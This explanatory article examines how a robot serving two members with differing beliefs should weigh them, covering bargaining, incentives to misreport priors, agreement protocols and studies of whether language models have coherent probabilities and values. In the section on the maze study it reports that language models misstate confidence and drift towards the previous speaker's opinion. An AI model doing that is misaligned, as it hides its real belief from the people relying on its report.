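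The sum on the right is the average of a squared ratio, weighted by the probabilities $m$. The average of the ratio itself is $\sum_o p_B(o) = 1$. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the sum is at least 1 and Bob's expected weight is at least $w_B$. If both weights are positive, Bob's expected weight equals $w_B$ only when the members make the same predictions. The proof for Alice is the same with the names exchanged.

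If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and give a red cake probabilities of 80% and 60%, Bob's weight falls to 43% after a red cake and rises to 67% after a green one. Each of them, using their own probabilities, expects to end up with an average weight of 52.4%. In the original example, with predictions of 90% and 10%, each expects to go from 50% to 82%. The weights always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is too optimistic.

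The proof applies at every later stage, including after Bob has lost most of his weight. After 50 typical cakes his weight is 1%, but he is still certain that the chance of red is 60%, so he thinks he has been unlucky. He expects the log odds to move in his favour by an average of 0.105 per cake, which would bring him level with Alice after about 44 more cakes.

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) simulated a market where this happens. Two kinds of trader insured themselves against changes in income and bet on which of two equally likely states would occur next. One kind knew the true odds, while the other put the chance of the first state at 55%. On the average path, the mistaken trader's share of total consumption fell from 49.3% to 43.2% over 100 periods, but he remained certain that he would eventually consume nearly everything. The researchers calculated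 that, compared with a market where everyone had correct beliefs, disagreement harmed him as much as a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption.

### Betting and markets

The running weights also describe how money moves between two people who bet in a particular way. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with €50. Every day, they each bet all their money, dividing it between red and green according to their own probabilities. They then share the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the colour that comes up. On the first day, Alice puts €40 on red and €10 on green, and Bob puts €30 on red and €20 on green.

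If the cake is red, Alice gets 40/70 of the €100, or €57, and Bob gets €43. Their shares of the money equal their running weights after a red cake, and this stays true as long as they bet this way. The bets imply a price of 70 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if the cake is red. That price is a linear pool of their two beliefs, weighted by wealth.

This way of betting follows a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, which maximises the expected growth rate of a gambler's wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility would bet the same way. Maximising expected profit instead can be disastrous. At a price of 70 cents, someone with a small amount of money who stakes it all on red has an expected profit of 14% a day, compared with about 5% for Alice, but loses everything at the first green cake.

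Economists have long asked whether markets shift wealth to people with accurate beliefs, even when those people don't follow Kelly's rule. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, and traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their next return eventually own everything. If nobody does this, the most accurate forecasters may lose to less accurate ones whose attitudes to risk lead them to make better bets.

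Sandroni (2000) shows in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that this exception disappears if traders choose how much to save and are equally patient. Accurate forecasters then prosper most and drive the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend the result to every Pareto-optimal way of dividing consumption over time. Whether a trader's consumption shrinks to nothing depends only on their beliefs and patience, not on their attitude to risk.

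Their result is about Pareto optimality, so it also applies to a robot that divides a good without any market. But it requires some conditions that the cake example doesn't meet, such as that a person's marginal utility grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under that condition, Bob's share would shrink gradually, whereas with cake he gets nothing as soon as his weight falls below 1/3.

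Patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob have logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, but Alice values each day's utility at 0.9 times the previous day's and Bob at 0.99 times. After 50 typical days, Alice's running odds are still about 97 to 1. But relative to the first day, Bob gives the fiftieth day 107 times as much weight as Alice does, so the robot gives him €52 of that day's €100. In the long run he gets almost everything, although Alice's forecasts are perfect. In effect, he has traded earlier consumption to her for later consumption.

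The market result also fails if traders can't make the bets they want. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset that doubles in value each period. One buyer knows this, while another thinks it triples. The optimist saves more because of his mistake, and the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from one half to under 2% in ten periods. The accurate buyer would bet against tripling, but no asset in the market lets him.

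A similar restriction for Alice and Bob would ban the robot from using the cake's colour to decide who gets it. The robot could then no longer settle their disagreement about colour. The policy theorem instead assumes that they let the robot's actions depend on everything it observes.

Another exception arises when the total amount to divide grows or shrinks without limit. The curvature of each person's utility function then affects who survives, even if everyone is equally patient and can make any bet.

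### What earns a member weight

The formula for the running weights doesn't contain the members' utilities, so the weights would move just as before if Alice wanted to throw every cake away and Bob wanted to feed a hungry neighbour. Critch concedes that this is a little counterintuitive, because the robot gives more priority to the better forecaster's *utility* as well as to their beliefs. The forecaster won that extra priority in a bet, which isn't evidence that they want better things.

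The bet can be about anything the robot observes. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they appear, her odds go up by a factor of 4.5. If they don't, her odds fall by a factor of 8. The change affects every later decision the robot makes, including decisions unrelated to the Horsemen.

Frequent observations can therefore matter more than important ones. Suppose the robot also checks a thermometer 50 times before it divides a cake, and Alice predicts each reading better than Bob by the same 0.092. The temperature readings alone will typically multiply her weight relative to Bob's by 97 before the robot cuts the cake. Bob may know far more about whether the cake will make them ill next year. But if the robot makes its last decision before anybody falls ill, that knowledge never increases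 his weight in the robot's decisions. It affects only the robot's estimate of what is good for Bob, since the robot uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for her.

Members who dislike this could limit which observations affect the weights. For example, they might ignore the thermometer and count only predictions about the cakes. But if they disagree about the temperature, both may still want to bet on it, even if they care only about cake. The restriction would then prevent the robot from giving them a policy that both prefer.

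### What a guaranteed minimum weight costs

Alice and Bob could protect themselves from losing all their influence by agreeing that the robot will never act on a running weight below some minimum. But each of them may expect to do worse under this agreement than without it.

In the original example, the two members start with equal weights, which become 90% and 10% after the robot sees the cake. A guaranteed minimum weight of 20% doesn't change the outcome, because the member with the other 80% still gets the whole cake. With a minimum of 40%, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, and each member expects 20 instead of 27.

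If the robot divides €100 and both members have logarithmic utility, any minimum above 10% has a cost. The last column of the table gives the guaranteed sum each member would consider exactly as good as the arrangement, judging by their own prior.

| Minimum weight | Winner gets | Loser gets | Worth in advance to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | €90 | €10 | €72 |
| 20% | €80 | €20 | €70 |
| 30% | €70 | €30 | €64 |
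| 40% | €60 | €40 | €58 |
| 50% | €50 | €50 | €50 |

The first increase, to a minimum of 20%, doubles what the loser gets, and each member gives up less than €3 of value in advance.

The same is true of a long series of observations. Suppose the robot sees 50 cakes and then divides €100 between the members who predict red with 80% and 60% probability. A minimum weight of 10% makes this division worth about 6% less to each of them, by their own prior. Each expects to have much more weight than the other by then, so each expects the minimum to reduce their own share. If Alice is right, the minimum will typically cost her about €9 and raise Bob's share from €1 to €10.

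A minimum doesn't always make both members worse off. If Bob starts with a weight of 5%, a guarantee of 20% may give him more at Alice's expense. But it is usually better to give him more by raising his starting weight and leaving the robot free to settle their bets. In the example with money, for any minimum that changes the robot's decisions, some starting weight gives both of them more by their own priors.

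The case for a minimum is stronger if we judge it by the true probabilities, which may differ from both members' beliefs. Blume and colleagues prove that when two people with different beliefs both consume something, a division that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto-optimal under any single true distribution. The division varies with events they disagree about, even when the total doesn't, and two people who shared the true beliefs would remove that variation.

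However, equal shares aren't necessarily better for both. In one of their examples, two people have logarithmic utility. One gives a state a 60% probability and the other gives it 40%, and each ends up with 60% of the goods in the state they think more likely. A fixed even split would be better for both only if the true probability is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the more accurate person does better with the bet than with an even split. Whoever sets the rules doesn't know the true probability either, so they can't tell which case applies.

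Blume and colleagues therefore compare market rules by their worst results over a range of possible beliefs. A borrowing limit works somewhat like a minimum weight because it caps how much a trader can lose. When the true probability was 50% and beliefs could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, a limit of two years' average income improved the worst-off trader's welfare in the worst case by the equivalent of 2.7% more consumption for life. A tax on trades, which slows a trader's losses without limiting their eventual size, produced a gain of 2.6%.

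These figures come from one simulated economy and are based on the true probabilities, which Alice and Bob don't use when they choose a policy. A minimum weight can protect Bob from what the true probabilities show to be a mistake. But Bob relies on his own probabilities and doesn't think he is making one, so he sees the minimum mainly as a limit on what he expects to win from Alice.

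## What must be settled before the two can commit?

The policy theorem guarantees that every Pareto-optimal policy fits some pair of starting weights, but Alice and Bob still have to choose the pair. As Critch points out, ignoring one member completely is also Pareto-optimal, but no two nations would agree to that. The theorem also assumes that the robot has the members' true beliefs, that neither member backs out later, and that they have already learned all they can from each other.

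### Bargaining over the starting weights

What Alice will accept depends on her *outside option*, the expected utility she gets if there is no deal. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the standard way to take this into account. A member's gain from a policy is the policy's expected utility to them, calculated with their own prior, minus their outside option. Nash's solution is the policy that maximizes the product of the members' gains.

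It is the only solution that meets four requirements. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. If the members swap positions, their payoffs must swap too. The units and zeros of the utility functions must not affect the choice. Removing policies that would not have been chosen must not change the choice either.

The product meets the third requirement. Tripling Bob's utilities triples his gain from every policy and therefore triples every product, so the same policy still has the largest product. Changing the zero of his utility scale adds the same amount to his expected utility and his outside option, so his gain, which is the difference between them, stays the same. Alice and Bob can therefore use this solution without deciding how a unit of her utility compares with a unit of his.

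The solution also implies weights. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the members' gains at the Nash outcome. A small change that adds $\delta_A$ to Alice's expected utility and $\delta_B$ to Bob's changes the product by about

$$g_B\,\delta_A + g_A\,\delta_B.$$

No available change can make this positive, or the product would not be at its maximum. The Nash outcome therefore also maximises a weighted sum, with weights in the ratio

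$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} = \frac{g_B}{g_A}.$$

The member with less to gain from the deal gets more weight per unit of utility.

If both outside options are 0, the gains equal the expected utilities, so the bet on the cake's colour again maximises their product, and the weights are equal. Now suppose somebody else offers Alice an arrangement worth 24 to her, while Bob's outside option is still 0. The robot should still give Alice all of a red cake, but it should split a green one with probability 3/4 and give it all to Bob otherwise. This policy is worth 28.5 to Alice and 20.25 to Bob. Their gains are 4.5 and 20.25, a ratio of 2 to 9, so Alice's starting weight is 9/11.

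Because the bet is a corner of the set of attainable points, the Nash outcome stays there until Alice's outside option passes 21, so a weaker offer would have made no difference. Between 21 and 25, each extra unit in her outside option raises her expected utility by 0.5 and lowers Bob's by 2.25.

The weight alone does not always determine which policy the robot should follow. At a weight of 9/11, the robot is indifferent between the bet, worth (27, 27), and a policy worth (29, 18) that always splits a green cake. If the outside options were worth 28 to Alice and 19 to Bob, the bet would leave Alice worse off than no deal and the other policy would leave Bob worse off, though some mixtures of the two would leave both better off. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the boundary is curved and each weight selects a single point.

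Nash's fourth requirement is the most disputed. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses a different set of axioms that also gives a unique solution. Its rule finds the most each member could gain without pushing the other below their outside option, then picks the point on the boundary where both members get the same fraction of their own maximum gain. When Alice's outside option is 24, that fraction is about 74%, which puts the outcome at about (28.4, 20.5), close to Nash's.

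The two rules can give different outcomes when the options change. Suppose both outside options are 0, and a new regulation forbids the robot to give Bob any part of a red cake. The bet never gave him any, so it is still Nash's solution. But the most Bob could hope for has fallen from 30 to 27, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves from (27, 27) to (27.5, 24.75). This will seem reasonable to someone who thinks Bob's best hopes should count in the bargaining, while someone who thinks only the realistic options matter will prefer Nash's rule. Neither rule is neutral on this question, and the members have to agree on one before they can use it.

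### Why Alice might lie about her prior

Suppose the robot asks both members for their priors and computes the Nash outcome from the answers, with outside options of 0. Bob answers honestly. Alice is 90% sure of red but says 60%.

By her stated prior, the bet is worth only 18 to her, compared with 27 to Bob. The robot can increase the product by giving her part of some green cakes. It gives her every red cake, and it splits a green one with probability 3/8 and gives it to Bob with probability 5/8. The robot believes this is worth 21 to Alice. By her true prior it is worth

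$$0.9\times 30 + 0.1\times\tfrac{3}{8}\times 20 = 27.75,$$

and to Bob it is worth

$$0.9\times\left(\tfrac{5}{8}\times 30+\tfrac{3}{8}\times 20\right)\approx 23.6.$$

Alice gains 0.75 and Bob loses about 3.4. A bolder lie pays better, up to a point.

| Alice's stated chance of red | If the cake is green | True value to Alice | True value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
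| 60% | split 3/8 of the time | 27.75 | 23.6 |
| 50% | split 3/4 of the time | 28.5 | 20.25 |
| 40% | always split | 29 | 18 |
| 10% | always split | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, Alice has overdone it. The robot thinks she agrees with Bob about the colour, which would leave them nothing to bet on, so it splits red cakes as well.

Bob can lie too. If he says he is 60% sure of green while Alice says she is 60% sure of red, the robot calculates that the bet is worth 18 to each and a split is worth 20. It splits the cake, and each loses 7 by their true priors. If Alice expects Bob to tell this lie, she does better by telling the truth, which gets her 23.6.

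Members also have an incentive to exaggerate their outside options, as Critch notes. Alice would raise her expected utility from 27 to 28.5 by claiming an outside option of 24 when she has none. If both members claim 28, no policy seems better than having no deal, and they turn down a bet that would give each an expected utility of 27.

Lying about beliefs has a further disadvantage if the robot will make many decisions, because the robot computes the running weights from the stated priors. When Alice understates her confidence in red, she gains less weight from each red cake, and she expects most cakes to be red. With a single cake, this loss is too small to deter her from lying.

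### What mechanism design can and cannot repair

Mechanism design is the study of rules that give people a reason to report private information honestly. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, apply it to members of a group who differ in both beliefs and values. They call a rule *strategyproof* if no member can gain by misreporting their beliefs or values, whatever the others report. They also require the rule to choose an act whenever all members consider it best.

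Some rules that pass make neither Alice nor Bob a dictator. One puts Alice in charge if the cake is red and Bob in charge if it is green, whatever they say about the odds. Each then asks for what they most want, and the result is the bet. Another starts with the opposite assignment and swaps it if Alice says red is more likely and Bob says green is. This also leads to the bet, and neither can gain by lying. Disagreement about the facts allows more rules to pass. When everyone knows the odds, only lotteries over dictators remain, according to a 1980 result of Aanund Hylland's that Bahel and Sprumont recount.

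The drawback is that every rule that passes must give some member their favourite outcome in each state, so the robot can never split a cake. If Alice and Bob both came to think the colours about equally likely, either rule above would be worth about 15 to each of them, compared with 20 for a split. Bahel and Sprumont prove that a strategyproof rule must be dictatorial if its choice is always Pareto-optimal by the members' own priors. Nash's solution always makes such a choice and is not dictatorial, so members must sometimes be able to gain by lying.

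Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, also require that members can easily see that honesty is in their interest. The worst result of telling the truth must be at least as good as the best result of any lie. Only dictatorship passes this stricter test. Alice and Bob may therefore have to trust a proof that honesty is safe.

These theorems apply only to rules that must work for every combination of beliefs and values and that exclude side payments. If members can make payments, the robot can charge for bad forecasts. Suppose each member must pay an outsider 10 units of utility times the squared error of their stated probability. Alice expects to pay 0.9 if she is honest and 1.8 if she says 60%, so the lie adds 0.9 to her expected payment and gains her only 0.75. None of the other lies in the table is profitable either, provided that Bob is honest.

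A charge like this works only if its value to Alice does not depend on the cake's colour. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that people overstate the chance of a state in which the reward for accuracy is worth more to them. If losing money hurts Alice more when she also has no cake, she will overstate the chance of green to reduce the charge in that case. Charges also can't deter misreports about events that nobody will observe, or that happen after the members have parted. They don't stop a member from exaggerating an outside option either, because that requires no forecast. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an object is worth to them, no voluntary scheme without a subsidy can in general guarantee every sale that would benefit both. Some deals that would benefit both Alice and Bob will likewise fail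 because each is holding out for more.

### Keeping the loser in the deal

Suppose they have signed, and the cake turns out to be red. The robot is about to give all of it to Alice. Bob wanted this policy when he valued it at 27, but it is now worth 0 to him. He would like to switch the robot off. Alice has no reason to release him, because any change that gives him cake takes it from her.

Critch and Russell write that making the bets explicit could help, provided that the parties "remained willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled". They leave to future work the task of modeling parties who keep some control over the system after building it.

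The possibility of withdrawal reduces what the deal is worth from the start. If either member could insist on an even split after seeing the cake, whoever lost the bet would always do so. Both would foresee this, so the policy would be worth 20 to each instead of 27. Each would therefore give up to 7 units for enforcement, although for conflicting reasons, because each is 90% sure that the *other* will be the one who wants to leave.

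One remedy is a deposit. If Bob would get half the cake by leaving, he stays as long as he would also forfeit a deposit worth more than 20 to him. The two lose little by making deposits if nobody leaves, but someone has to hold each deposit, recognise when its owner has left and then refuse to return it. Two nations that share an AI system may have nobody they both trust to do this.

Without enforcement, the robot can only offer policies that each member will still accept later. This works like guaranteeing each member a minimum weight. If the robot is dividing €100 between members with logarithmic utility, and either can leave with €20 after seeing the colour, each member's minimum weight is effectively 20%. If either can leave with €50, no bet is possible.

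Over a longer series of decisions, the loser may still want to stay. After 50 cakes, Bob may have 1% of the weight but be sure that his luck will turn, so he may prefer staying to having no robot. But he would always rather start again with half the weight, which gives him a strong reason to threaten to leave. If Alice expects to give in, the weights will not shift far before they are reset.

### Knowing each other's priors and still disagreeing

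The theorem assumes that both priors are *common knowledge*. Alice knows Bob's prior, Bob knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows this, and so on. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 seems to exclude this situation. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) gives a standard statement of it, which is that if two agents start with the same prior, observe different things and update by Bayes' rule, and their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

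To prove this by contradiction, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives red 90% and Bob gives it 10%. Let $M$ be the set of states consistent with this common knowledge. Alice's observations divide $M$ into cases that she can tell apart. Her probability for red is 90% in each case, since otherwise the 90% would not be common knowledge. The probability of red given $M$ under their shared prior is an average over these cases, so it is also 90%. Bob's observations divide $M$ differently, but the same argument gives 10%, which is a contradiction because one prior cannot give red two different probabilities given $M$.

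"Prior" means something different in each theorem. In the policy theorem, a member's prior is what they believe when the robot is set up, after all their discussions. In Aumann's theorem, it is what they believed before they observed anything. Alice's 90% is a prior in the policy theorem, but Aumann would count it as the result of updating. Alice and Bob can therefore have different priors in the policy theorem without contradicting Aumann's, but only if at least one of his premises fails for them.

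They may have had different original priors. This is the simplest explanation, but it is uncomfortable for Alice. If no observation accounts for the disagreement, she has to believe that she happened to start with a better prior than Bob did, and he can believe the same about himself. Alternatively, she may think that he has updated badly, in which case she can learn little from his 10%. She may also doubt that he really believes 10%, with good grounds, for the reasons given on the previous pages.

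Imperfect communication is a weaker explanation. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that when agents with the same prior have only approximate common knowledge of each other's probabilities, those probabilities can still differ only by a limited amount. The result covers noisy messages. A little noise could explain a gap between 52% and 48%, but probably not one between 90% and 10%.

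Critch and Russell say it is enough for the members to have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the robot cannot mediate, which is a weaker condition than full common knowledge. If Bob still has information that Alice lacks, Critch imagines her giving up some of her weight in exchange for it. He suggests that each member could state their probability as a function of the other's, and the pair could then look for probabilities that are consistent with each other. There may be several, and he does not know how to choose among them.

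Such trades are difficult because information is worth more to Bob while he keeps it secret. Suppose he has seen that the cake is green. If he says nothing and takes the bet, he gets the whole cake, worth 30. If he tells Alice and she believes him, they have nothing left to bet on, and Nash's solution with outside options of 0 gives him half the cake, worth 20. Alice can work this out, so Bob's eagerness to bet should make her less sure that the cake is red. She should accept the bet only if she is confident that he has no such secret.

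### Agreement protocols between people and AI models

Aumann's theorem describes agreement once everything is common knowledge, but not how agents get there. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a kind of conversation that could get them there. In its example, a predictive model has learned from far more patients than a doctor has, but the doctor has noticed things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns stating a prediction, each revising it in response to the other's, until their predictions are close enough.

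Collina and colleagues assume *conversation calibration* rather than a shared prior or perfect Bayesian reasoning. Over a long series of cases, when the model predicts 70%, the event must happen 70% of the time, even among only the cases where the doctor had just predicted, for example, 40%. The doctor must meet the same condition. Under these assumptions, their predictions come within $\epsilon$ of each other in all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases after at most $1/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ messages. To be within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, they need at most 1,000 messages. Their final predictions also have a lower average squared error than either party's first ones.

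A thousand messages is a lot for a doctor, but this is an upper limit, and real conversations might be much shorter. If the parties exchange only recommended treatments, the limit falls to $1/(\epsilon\delta)$, where $\epsilon$ is now how much worse each thinks the other's recommendation is, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The same figures give 100 messages. Exact agreement can take longer. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who keep naming the action they expect to be best may exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even in problems that a short exchange of the right information would solve.

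Calibration limits persistent disagreement. If Alice gives red a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10% for every cake in a long series, red cannot come up at both rates, so at least one of them is miscalibrated and the record will show it. Two members who both stay calibrated while exchanging forecasts like these can disagree widely in only a small share of cases. The policy theorem's bets therefore matter most for one-off events and for questions whose answers come too late or too rarely to build up a record.

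The protocol combines only beliefs. The doctor and the model both judge the recommendations they exchange by the doctor's utility function, so neither can gain by misleading the other. Bob, who has seen the green cake, can gain by misleading the other agent.

Even without such motives, two agents can agree but fail to pool what they know. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a puzzle whose clues are divided between two agents. If the agents exchange exact probabilities, each message adds a clue and they end up using all of them. If they exchange only their preferred actions, every message repeats the first agent's choice. They agree from the start, but in one version with three clues their choice differs from the best one a quarter of the time.

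Shi and colleagues then had language models solve mazes together, with each model seeing a different view of the maze. Asking the models to state probabilities often worked no better than asking for actions. The researchers note that language models are known to overstate or understate their confidence and to drift towards whatever the previous speaker said, and that both faults can distort the stated probabilities. Using past conversations to adjust each probability to match how often such statements had proved right improved the results for all the models tested. If one member drifts towards the other's opinion, the disagreement will appear resolved, and the robot will treat the two priors as equal even though it never learned that member's own prior.

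## Do people and current AI systems fit the assumptions?

The theorems assume that each member has one probability function and one utility function, and the policy theorem also requires the members to report them. If one member is a person and the other is a language model, researchers can test whether either has such functions.

People depart from the theory in well-known ways. Many prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a prize one-third larger, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. This pattern, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both.

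People's probabilities don't always sum to one either. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the probabilities they give a hypothesis and its opposite sum to about one, but when all the possibilities are divided among three or more hypotheses, the probabilities sum to more than one. People also judge a hypothesis more likely when it is described as a list of its parts.

### Do language models have coherent probabilities?

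Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models by treating their probabilities as prices for bets. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events involving the next day's return, each asked about in a separate session. A program then searched for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. No such set exists if the probabilities are coherent.

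In one especially incoherent set of answers, the probability was 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for one or the other. If a ticket on each event pays €1 when the event happens, a trader can buy the first two tickets for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per ticket.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per euro staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. But coherence depended on the wording of the question. Adding a news headline about the company made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase its incoherence tenfold.

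Small inconsistencies in a model's probabilities matter if a robot uses those probabilities to calculate running weights, because it multiplies the probabilities of many observations. In the example above, the probability of a small move in either direction is 81.67% if the robot asks for it directly, but 78.33% if it adds up the parts. After 50 days of small moves, this difference alone would change the model's odds against the other member by a factor of about eight.

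Another test uses the law of total probability. Alice used this law to get her 26% chance of a beep from the colour sensor. She multiplied the chance of a beep for each colour by her probability for that colour, then added the results. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probabilities satisfy the law when the models have to infer the hidden possibilities from context. The most and least coherent models differed by a factor of about 4.5. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with smaller violations, and persistent violations were a sign that an answer was wrong.

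GPT-4 also gives different probabilities when researchers repeat the same question about an event, and its answers vary most for events to which it assigns intermediate probabilities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people show the same pattern. A robot that asks either member for a prior therefore gets one sample from a range of possible answers.

AI systems may become more consistent with training. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts. The model's forecasts became more consistent with each other, although the training did not target consistency.

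### Do they have coherent values?

The best-known evidence that current AI systems fit the assumptions comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked 23 language models to say which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers.

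The fitted function allows for some randomness. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. As the gap grows, its choice becomes nearly certain.

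This function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. As models grew, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the models had to infer the odds themselves.

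Models' answers matched their fitted utilities less closely when they were not choosing between two options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If Alice prefers half a cake to an apple, she should also prefer a whole cake to the apple. To test whether language models' preferences follow this pattern, they wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from the earlier study, ordered from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

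When the models compared two versions on the same ladder, they chose the more attractive one 97% of the time on average. But they often broke this order when they compared the versions with an outside statement. A model passed a test only if it never chose a more attractive version over the outside statement less often than it chose a less attractive one. On average, the models passed 59.5% of these tests, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1%.

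These pass rates can understate a model's coherence, because a dip from 50% to 48% anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. They can also overstate it, because a model that always chose the outside statement would pass, since its choices would never go in the wrong direction. This may have raised Opus 4.6's pass rates, because its average choices changed little from one end of the ladders to the other.

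The results of the two studies also differ on whether larger models are more coherent. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 without reasoning passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the ladder tests, from smallest to largest. Reasoning raised each score by 17 to 33 percentage points, but the middle model still did best. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found fewer preference cycles in more capable models. They tested 20 models from ten companies and required each to start the task it had chosen. Both findings could be correct, because Ajayi and colleagues compared sizes within one model family and tested a stricter kind of coherence.

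Wang and colleagues also found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position, either first or second. They removed this effect statistically before calculating preferences, which makes sense for measuring a model's average tendencies. But a joint agent that asked the model only once would get the bias along with the preference.

Even a coherent set of choices may not predict what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions that predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In each prompt, they promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

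Work for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard had a much larger effect, with a win rate of 76.8%. The models' work got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so the promised outcomes did have some effect.

This result is a problem for anyone who treats the fitted utilities as motives. It matters less for the policy theorem, which requires a member to rank policies but not to work harder for the ones it prefers. However, a ranking that describes only a model's answers to questions about parrots and property rights would be a poor guide to the model's choices as a member of a joint agent.

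### Beliefs and values in the same decision

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested probabilities and utilities together. They gave models simplified medical cases in four areas, including heart disease and infant crying. In each case, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate session, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient was ill.

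The researchers needed both answers because a model's choices alone couldn't reveal its probabilities, just as Carol's choices couldn't reveal her beliefs. If missing an illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't allowed, a model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 1/6. A model that diagnoses illness more often could be giving more weight to missed illnesses or assigning illness a higher probability. Once the researchers had the model's probabilities, they could estimate the relative weights it gave to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

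The table shows how often each model's decisions were the best ones according to its probabilities and different estimates of its costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs refitted after it saw its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
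| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The first column suggests that a robot can't learn a model's values by asking for them. The second shows some coherence, but this is less impressive than it looks because some models deferred in almost every case, which is an easy pattern to fit.

The last column is the biggest problem for the theory. A Bayesian's decisions shouldn't change when it is told a probability it already holds, because it has learned nothing new. But the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. The costs also changed when Yamin and colleagues supplied the correct probabilities. Dietrich's argument for geometric pooling assumes that learning changes beliefs but not utilities, and these models don't satisfy that assumption. The models all date from 2025, so current ones might do better.

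### Who predicts better?

Running weights give more influence to whichever member predicts the robot's observations better, so it matters whether the person or the AI is likely to do so. The answer changed during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI systems and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question to forecast was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

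A single tournament is weak evidence about whether people or AI systems forecast better in general. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. ForecastBench, a changing set of questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides stronger evidence. In July, the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Parity means the difference between their scores was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that AI is ahead.

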